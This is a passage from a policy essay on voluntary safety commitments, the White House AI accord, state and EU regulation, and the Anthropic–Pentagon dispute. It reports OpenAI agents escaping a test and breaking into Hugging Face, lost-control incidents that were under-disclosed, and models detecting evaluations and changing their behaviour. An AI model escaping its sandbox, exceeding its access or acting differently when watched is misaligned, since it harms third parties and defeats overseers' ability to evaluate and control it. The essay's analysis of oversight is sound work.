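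By METR's count in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. The 12 included all the leading American developers. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu were among the eight that hadn't.

Publishing a framework is much easier than obeying one, but developers can fall short even on publishing when a launch is urgent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the world's best models, in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, while Google described the first release as experimental. A safety report is most useful before people start using the model, though this delay did no obvious harm.

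The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, grades developers on their safety practices. For its December 2025 index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or worse. For the second edition in a row, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

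The institute's ranking of American companies resembles that of Wang and colleagues, although different people made them using different methods. Both rankings rely heavily on what companies publish, so they reward a company for writing a lot about safety. The rankings may be similar for that reason, or because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google really are more careful than the rest.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

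None of these scores tracks a single promise as it becomes harder to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows this kind of tracking because the company has published every version, along with its reasons for most of the changes.

The first version, published in September 2023, set out a series of increasingly strict AI Safety Levels. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. If it didn't, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause deployment as well as development. The 2023 text made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, but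 Anthropic would have had to consult governments before using it.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the commitment but widened the exception in a footnote. If any rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to act. In the same version, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It also extended the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six.

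The policy began to cost something in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its next model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make weapons. Anthropic put the policy's stricter safeguards in place, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. An early version of the filters had added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. No law required these safeguards, so they are fair evidence that a developer will bear a moderate cost to keep its word. However, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated thieves among its own staff.

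In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The third major version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if careful developers paused and careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice.

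In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models arrived before such trials finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing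 "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

These reasons may all be sincere, and the one about careless rivals is a serious argument. It is also almost exactly the argument the critics predicted a developer would make. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless.

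Defenders of mutual advantage can answer that they never expected this promise to last. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, which is more than even Gauthier's constrained maximiser would do. The revision is more awkward for defenders of trust. Anthropic's rules required its board to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the people with a duty to humanity let Anthropic drop the promise. They may have been right that humanity was better off without it, but then outsiders can't use the existence of such a duty to tell which promises a developer will keep.

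Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain. Those commitments make no exception for when rivals are careless, so they are hard to reconcile with the new policy.

Anthropic added some obligations in exchange. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed one of them. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it says the goals aren't "hard commitments". If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that rivals already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve. Outsiders can therefore see more of what Anthropic does than they could in 2023, but Anthropic has committed to less in advance. Its page of old versions lists three more revisions by 26 May 2026, making four versions in about three months.

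### Clauses for when a rival goes first

Before Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, other developers had already reserved the right to relax their safeguards. OpenAI did so in its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework and Meta in its Frontier AI Framework, all in versions from early 2025.

| Framework | When the developer may do less | What it must do in return |
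|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, avoid adding much to the overall risk and keep its safeguards at a more protective level |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers haven't adopted similar measures | Nothing specific |
| Meta, February 2025 | People can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, because the highest threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Nothing specific |
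| Anthropic, February 2026 | A serious rival lacks strong safeguards, and Anthropic has no clear lead | Compare itself with rivals in its risk report and get the board's and the Trust's approval |

Anthropic's clause is weakest when competitive pressure is greatest. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, if it clearly leads or if every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. It makes no promise to delay in a close race if even one of those competitors cannot show this. Yet the developers who called for a slowdown in September said they were in a close race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes the biggest risks when the runner-up is just behind.

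One argument for such clauses is that conditional pledges did well in Han and colleagues' simulations. A developer that announces its conditions in advance is also more honest than one that promises to pause unconditionally and then doesn't. If every developer had the same clause and could see what the others did, they might all stay careful for years.

Developers can't see each other's safeguards that well, and each decides for itself whether a rival has dropped them first. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance in a given year of concluding, rightly or wrongly, that a rival has dropped its safeguards, and relaxing their own in response. The chance that at least one does so is 41%, and the others would then have a real reason to follow. A sixth developer with no safety framework could also lead them to relax their safeguards.

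### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

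The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking into systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
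3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

Banks check themselves in a similar way. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

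The accord doesn't commit anyone to slow down, perhaps because of who wrote it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. The developers may have agreed so quickly because one of those least willing to slow down had chosen the terms.

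Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this isn't the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord's text lists no penalty for ignoring it. The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much it settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, while David Sacks, as Basu reports, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

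Commentators were also divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the risks.

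The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls. For the fourth layer, each company promised only that it "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

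*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has a 120-day deadline, which falls in mid-February. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risks, including the control of models. The companies will therefore have written their minimum standards before the government has settled its view of the risks.

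### How the accord does on the four tests

The accord has not yet required companies to do anything expensive. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $127,000 a minute, so even a $50 million audit would cost it less than seven hours' revenue. If all six companies meet their deadlines, they will have shown only that they keep promises that cost them little. Acting on an audit will become costly when the auditor finds a serious fault in a model that is ready for release, but the accord doesn't require the company to hold the model back.

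The signatories can change the accord largely as they like. They fill in its content at their own meetings, and nothing in it stops a company from leaving. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event without signing and faced no consequences.

Each company also judges its own breaches. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and neither the public nor the government has a right to see the findings. As Desai points out, a developer that dislikes a finding could press the auditor to narrow the audit. An auditor that the developer chose and pays may well agree.

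It is harder to say on whose behalf the companies and the president made the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump as saying, "I signed it as president." An elected president has a much better claim to act for the public than Zuckerberg does. But a president makes binding rules under powers granted by the Constitution or Congress. Trump used none of those powers here, so his signature makes the accord look like a public act without binding anyone to it.

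Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check whether they have kept them. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in that it has dates and most of its signatories build frontier models, but it makes it no easier for the public to check compliance.

The law may offer some recourse when developers break such promises. The Federal Trade Commission has often sued companies for deceiving customers by ignoring their own privacy policies, and it could try the same with safety promises. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The commission would also struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise only to pursue a goal.

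### Chemical plants after Bhopal

The American chemical industry tried promises without penalties long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main American chemical association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with their neighbours. In its first decade the programme required no outside inspection, and the association didn't expel members for breaking the codes.

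King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering about 3,600 plants and 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Because big plants pollute more and some products are dirtier to make, they estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of each size and type, then measured how far each firm was above or below that.

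Members of the programme polluted more than comparable firms. The industry as a whole became cleaner in these years, but members didn't improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm with a poor record can benefit from the programme's reputation without improving its own performance.

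Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, with data up to 2001, found much the same for pollution. Members' plants released about 16% more toxic air pollution, weighted by how harmful it was, than they would have outside the programme. But they also found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Chemical companies seem to have kept the promises that also protected themselves, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while fumes drift over other people's houses.

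If AI developers behave like the chemical firms, the accord will probably do most to prevent failures that embarrass the developer or expose it to theft, and least to prevent harm to people outside the company. The comparison is a little unfair to the accord, which includes outside auditors from the start, while the chemical association began to require outside certification only in the 2000s. Journalists and rivals can also watch six famous companies much more easily than hundreds of chemical firms.

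### Promises that become laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly reply that a promise that doesn't bind may still show lawmakers what a workable rule looks like. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own within months, and argues that the principles behind them informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. GovAI likewise sees such frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

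Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause even if the law had covered it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary because the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document.

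In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre within ten years, but they only got to about 154. The European Union then passed a law in 2009 that set a limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for every gram above it, and the industry met the limit two years early. Some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, as the gap between test results and real driving grew to around 40%. Even so, the failed promise gave lawmakers an agreed measure and a clear record of who had missed the target.

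Promises can also postpone laws. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation. Trump still opposes such legislation, and bills are stalled in Congress. Companies that want to avoid a law have a reason to offer milder commitments first. Whether the accord leads to legislation probably depends on whether the companies visibly break it. If they keep its easy terms, opponents of regulation can cite their compliance as evidence that a law is unnecessary.

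### Evidence that could settle the question

Both sides expect developers to keep easy promises, so more scores like those of Wang and colleagues won't do much to settle the disagreement. A better study would record what a company gives up to keep each promise and compare the hard promises with the easy ones. It would also record when a company loosens a rule, because a change made two years before the rule applies is more likely to reflect something the company has learned than a change made the week before.

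Researchers could test the accord's effect by comparing its six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign but scored 73% and 67% on the 2023 commitments, close to the signatories' scores. They could follow all eight companies as King and Lenox followed chemical firms. If the signatories improve no faster than the other two, the accord has probably changed little. Eight companies are too few for statistics, and Microsoft and Amazon may have stayed out because they already had similar controls, but a large difference would still be informative. Researchers would need to see the auditors' reports, which the companies could agree at their next meeting to publish.

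The best evidence would be a developer giving up something large to keep a promise. OpenAI's partial pause after the July break-in is a start, but OpenAI hadn't promised it and had its own reasons to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic would face a better test if it took a clear lead, because it has promised that it would then hold back a highly capable model until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. Anthropic decides whether those conditions apply, so outside evaluators would have to say whether they agreed.

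## Whether governments can stand above the companies

Developers can rewrite their own promises, but public rules are an improvement only if a government can make companies follow them. The government has to know enough to judge what developers are doing, be independent enough to act against them, and obey the law itself. If it doesn't obey the law, it is only imposing its own will, like the judge Kant worried about who could rewrite the law to suit the case.

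Believers in public authority think governments have regulated banks and medicines tolerably well and can learn to do the same with AI. Some sceptics expect any AI regulator to end up serving the interests of the largest developers. Others think governments already rely on the companies too heavily to discipline them.

### Laws now in force

The European Union has the strongest law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. On 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes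 and impose fines.

A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, and according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, it made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing them.

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act followed a few months later.

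| | EU AI Act (most advanced models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What must a large developer do? | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours |
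| What is the largest fine? | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | Yes | No | No |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so a European fine could reach $2 billion. If the Commission had a 50% chance of catching a breach, a fine of that size would deter any breach worth less than $1 billion to the company. A single Californian fine wouldn't deter a breach worth more than $1 million even if detection were certain, although the attorney general could try to count the breach as several violations.

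The state laws are also less secure than the European one. xAI has sued to overturn a different Californian law, which makes AI companies disclose what data they train on, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Some politicians in Washington want to override state AI laws altogether. Congress dropped one such proposal in 2025, and 36 state attorneys general from both parties then opposed another, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

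California has kept adding rules. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state set up systems that month for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The White House accord left open who counts as an independent auditor, so companies could end up using California's criteria.

### Bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier developers. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of these proposals to advance. Another group was negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026) describes a draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that would give AI firms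 a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Republicans blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. It was one of two AI safety bills that supporters tried to fast-track that month. The Senate can pass a bill this way only if nobody objects, so the failure is weak evidence of how many senators oppose mandatory review. Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing his own bill after a Republican objected to it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

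The elections of 3 November improved the bills' chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

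Democrats don't agree among themselves either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from their own committees. This is a mild case of what Marx described, officials treating the state as their property.

### Whether regulators know enough

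The European unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* National regulators, who will enforce much of the rest of the Act, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

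European officials also depend on the companies for news of incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) that the EU learned of OpenAI's July break-in from a company blog post. An association of small technology firms told Tech Policy Press that Europe's response had been "silence" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

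The AI Office has since become more active. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose the largest risks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. Such ways of getting information may matter more than the number of staff. A handful of METR researchers found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic let them see the evidence.

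Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff. It has tested many frontier models before release, but only because developers let it. It can't compel a company to hand over a model, and it can't block a model's release.

Governments may struggle to fix some of this ignorance with staff or legal powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AI evaluators with nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and test for traces of enriched uranium. AI evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Frontier models can also detect when they're being tested, with nearly 80% accuracy, and change their behaviour in response.

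Rost also points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works inside. How much a regulator needs to know therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that can't tell whether a model is safe can withhold permission if the developer must prove safety before release, but has to allow the release if the regulator must prove danger. The American proposals differ most on this point, and legislators can settle it without hiring engineers.

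### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five sets of customer data.

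OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the company then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again and decided not to release a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. No regulator had ordered any of this, so defenders of voluntary restraint can fairly count it in their favour.

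The laws on frontier AI had little bearing on the break-in. SB 53 makes developers report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The European duties applied, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

### Suing afterwards

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older and more general laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's air. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI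 over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. If the judge instead found that OpenAI had deceived five million Californian users, and counted each user as a violation, they would total $25 billion. Judges do sometimes find very large numbers of violations. In 2020 a California court found about 275,000 in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and set a penalty of $344 million, which an appeals court cut to $302 million.

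OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, but American courts have long doubted that a careless industry can set its own standard of care. In a well-known 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

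Bonta also wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. Such an order would bind OpenAI in the full sense. OpenAI couldn't cancel it and would have to comply even when that was expensive. A judge would decide whether OpenAI had breached it, and the state would have obtained it on the public's behalf. Anthropic and Google would presumably read the order closely, but it wouldn't apply to them.

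A court remedy may also come late. Ten Californian cities and counties used the same nuisance law against makers of lead paint, in a case that began in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million. A frontier developer could release dozens of models in that time. Florida is trying to move faster by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has independent safeguards.

### Money in politics

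Developers' lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI spent about $260,000 on lobbying the federal government in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from about $280,000 to just over $3 million. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million in 2025.

Companies and their investors have put far more into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised $125 million in 2025, including large gifts from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put about $65 million into funds for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, less than three hours' revenue at its recent rate, to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

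Some lobbying gives legislators facts they couldn't easily get elsewhere, but the lobbying over New York's RAISE Act is more worrying. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million. While technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes. The final version has no such ban, and its fines are a tenth as large. Developers got much of what they wanted, though Hochul may have had good reasons for the changes, such as matching California's law so that companies face one set of rules.

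Yet the companies' money hasn't made the government obey them. Voters said in November that they cared about AI, and many of the winning candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents and safeguards.

### Governments that need the companies

A government may be reluctant to restrain developers even if no one lobbies it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of America's economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution because much of the equipment was imported. Still, a president who wants growth has a reason to leave the industry alone, and Trump promised in September 2026 that his administration wouldn't "hinder or stifle" it.

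Armed forces need the companies too. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Other countries depend on American developers without any authority over them. After the Trump administration briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the British government began to study what losing the best American models would cost its economy. A government in that position will hesitate to fine the company that supplies its models.

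In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that writers too often assume a state and a company can gain power only at each other's expense. Singh and Reuel distinguish four kinds of action, because the state can strengthen or weaken the company and the company can do the same to the state.

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
|---|---|---|
| What a state can do | Subsidise developers, shield them from competition law, give them priority for chips and electricity | Fine them, break them up, require safety tests, cut off power or computing |
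| What a company can do | Supply weapons and surveillance, raise productivity, improve public services | Threaten to move abroad, lobby for weak rules, keep its models secret |

Nvidia and the Trump administration have done several of these things at once. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese buyers. In November 2026 Huang resigned over a personal scandal with possible links to Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring him back. The board reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. It is hard to say who controlled whom. Trump showed that he could move the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and he used that power to rescue an ally whose company his own officials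 are supposed to regulate.

Singh and Reuel mention the British East India Company, which had its own army and collected taxes. When the Company needed a loan of £1.4 million in 1773, Parliament made it accept new supervision. Parliament then tightened its control in stages and abolished the Company's rule over India in 1858. So a state can subordinate a company that it relies on and whose shareholders sit in its legislature. But this took 85 years, Parliament ended the Company's rule only after a huge rebellion, and the Crown then ruled India without the consent of Indians.

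### Whom Anthropic's proposals would help

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He says the company frightens the public to get strict rules that only a company like Anthropic can easily afford to follow. Sacks calls the result a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and expects it to delay models and set the United States back in its competition with China.

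Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. The testing law it proposed in June, for example, would exempt smaller companies. Kahn, who sides with Amodei, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

The exemptions answer the charge for start-ups, but they help a company just above the revenue threshold of $500 million a year less. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they would take a tenth of that company's revenue, but less than a thousandth of the revenue of a developer as large as Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by charging for the tests in proportion to revenue.

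In October Anthropic faced nearly the opposite complaint. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had privately sent a few congressional offices a draft bill that safety advocates found too weak. Under the draft, outside evaluators would report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could then ask a court to block a model, but only if the model created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would override SB 53 and some other state laws. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which already had bipartisan support.

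This draft puts the burden of proof on the government, where a lack of knowledge does the most damage. It also falls far short of the aviation regulator Amodei has publicly used as a comparison, which can ground a plane. Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The episode is a good argument for drafting such laws in public, whether Anthropic has been seeking rules that are too strict or too lax.

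### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to set limits on the state. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Governments normally use this kind of label to keep products from suppliers with links to a hostile country out of military systems.

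Officials had also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude on their terms. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested the rehearing on 13 October. Full appeals courts seldom grant such requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation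 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's best argument is that a private company must not set terms for the state. Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, but they did not elect Amodei. If a supplier could change or withdraw a model because it disapproved of an operation, it would have a veto over national defence. Kant's point that one person's will can't be a law for everyone else applies even when the company means well.

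Anthropic's best argument is that a state must not punish a company for its views. Any supplier may decline to sell on terms it dislikes, and the government can then buy from someone else. A designation also pushes other military contractors away from the company. If officials can impose it on a firm that disagrees with them in public, other firms will keep quiet, and the public will lose one of its few sources of informed criticism.

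These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The government may be entitled to refuse Anthropic's conditions and end the contract, but that doesn't entitle it to label the company a supply-chain risk. The appeals court's reasoning is troubling because every developer that updates its models has some ability to influence them, so OpenAI and Google could be supply-chain risks under the same test. If officials apply that test only to the company that argued with them, they are basing the decision on something else.

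The case also exposes a gap in the law, which Congress could fill by deciding when the armed forces may use AI to choose targets or to analyse Americans' data. A company then wouldn't need to bargain over these questions, and a defence secretary couldn't settle them alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether the state is bound by law. Officials had to defend the designation before judges, and they lost once. But Anthropic has told investors that its challenge could damage its reputation whatever the outcome. A smaller company might not have dared to sue.

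### Rating the authorities

Rost tries to measure how well existing arrangements for governing AI meet the standards that political philosophers set for legitimate authority. Rost rates six arrangements against six standards, judging each combination strong, adequate, strained or failing. Four of the arrangements are most relevant to frontier developers. One of them, the regulation of AI in medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows what an experienced regulator can do with a simpler technology.

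| Standard | FDA, medical devices | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it justify its decisions to the people they bind? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Must someone answer for conduct, with consequences? | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
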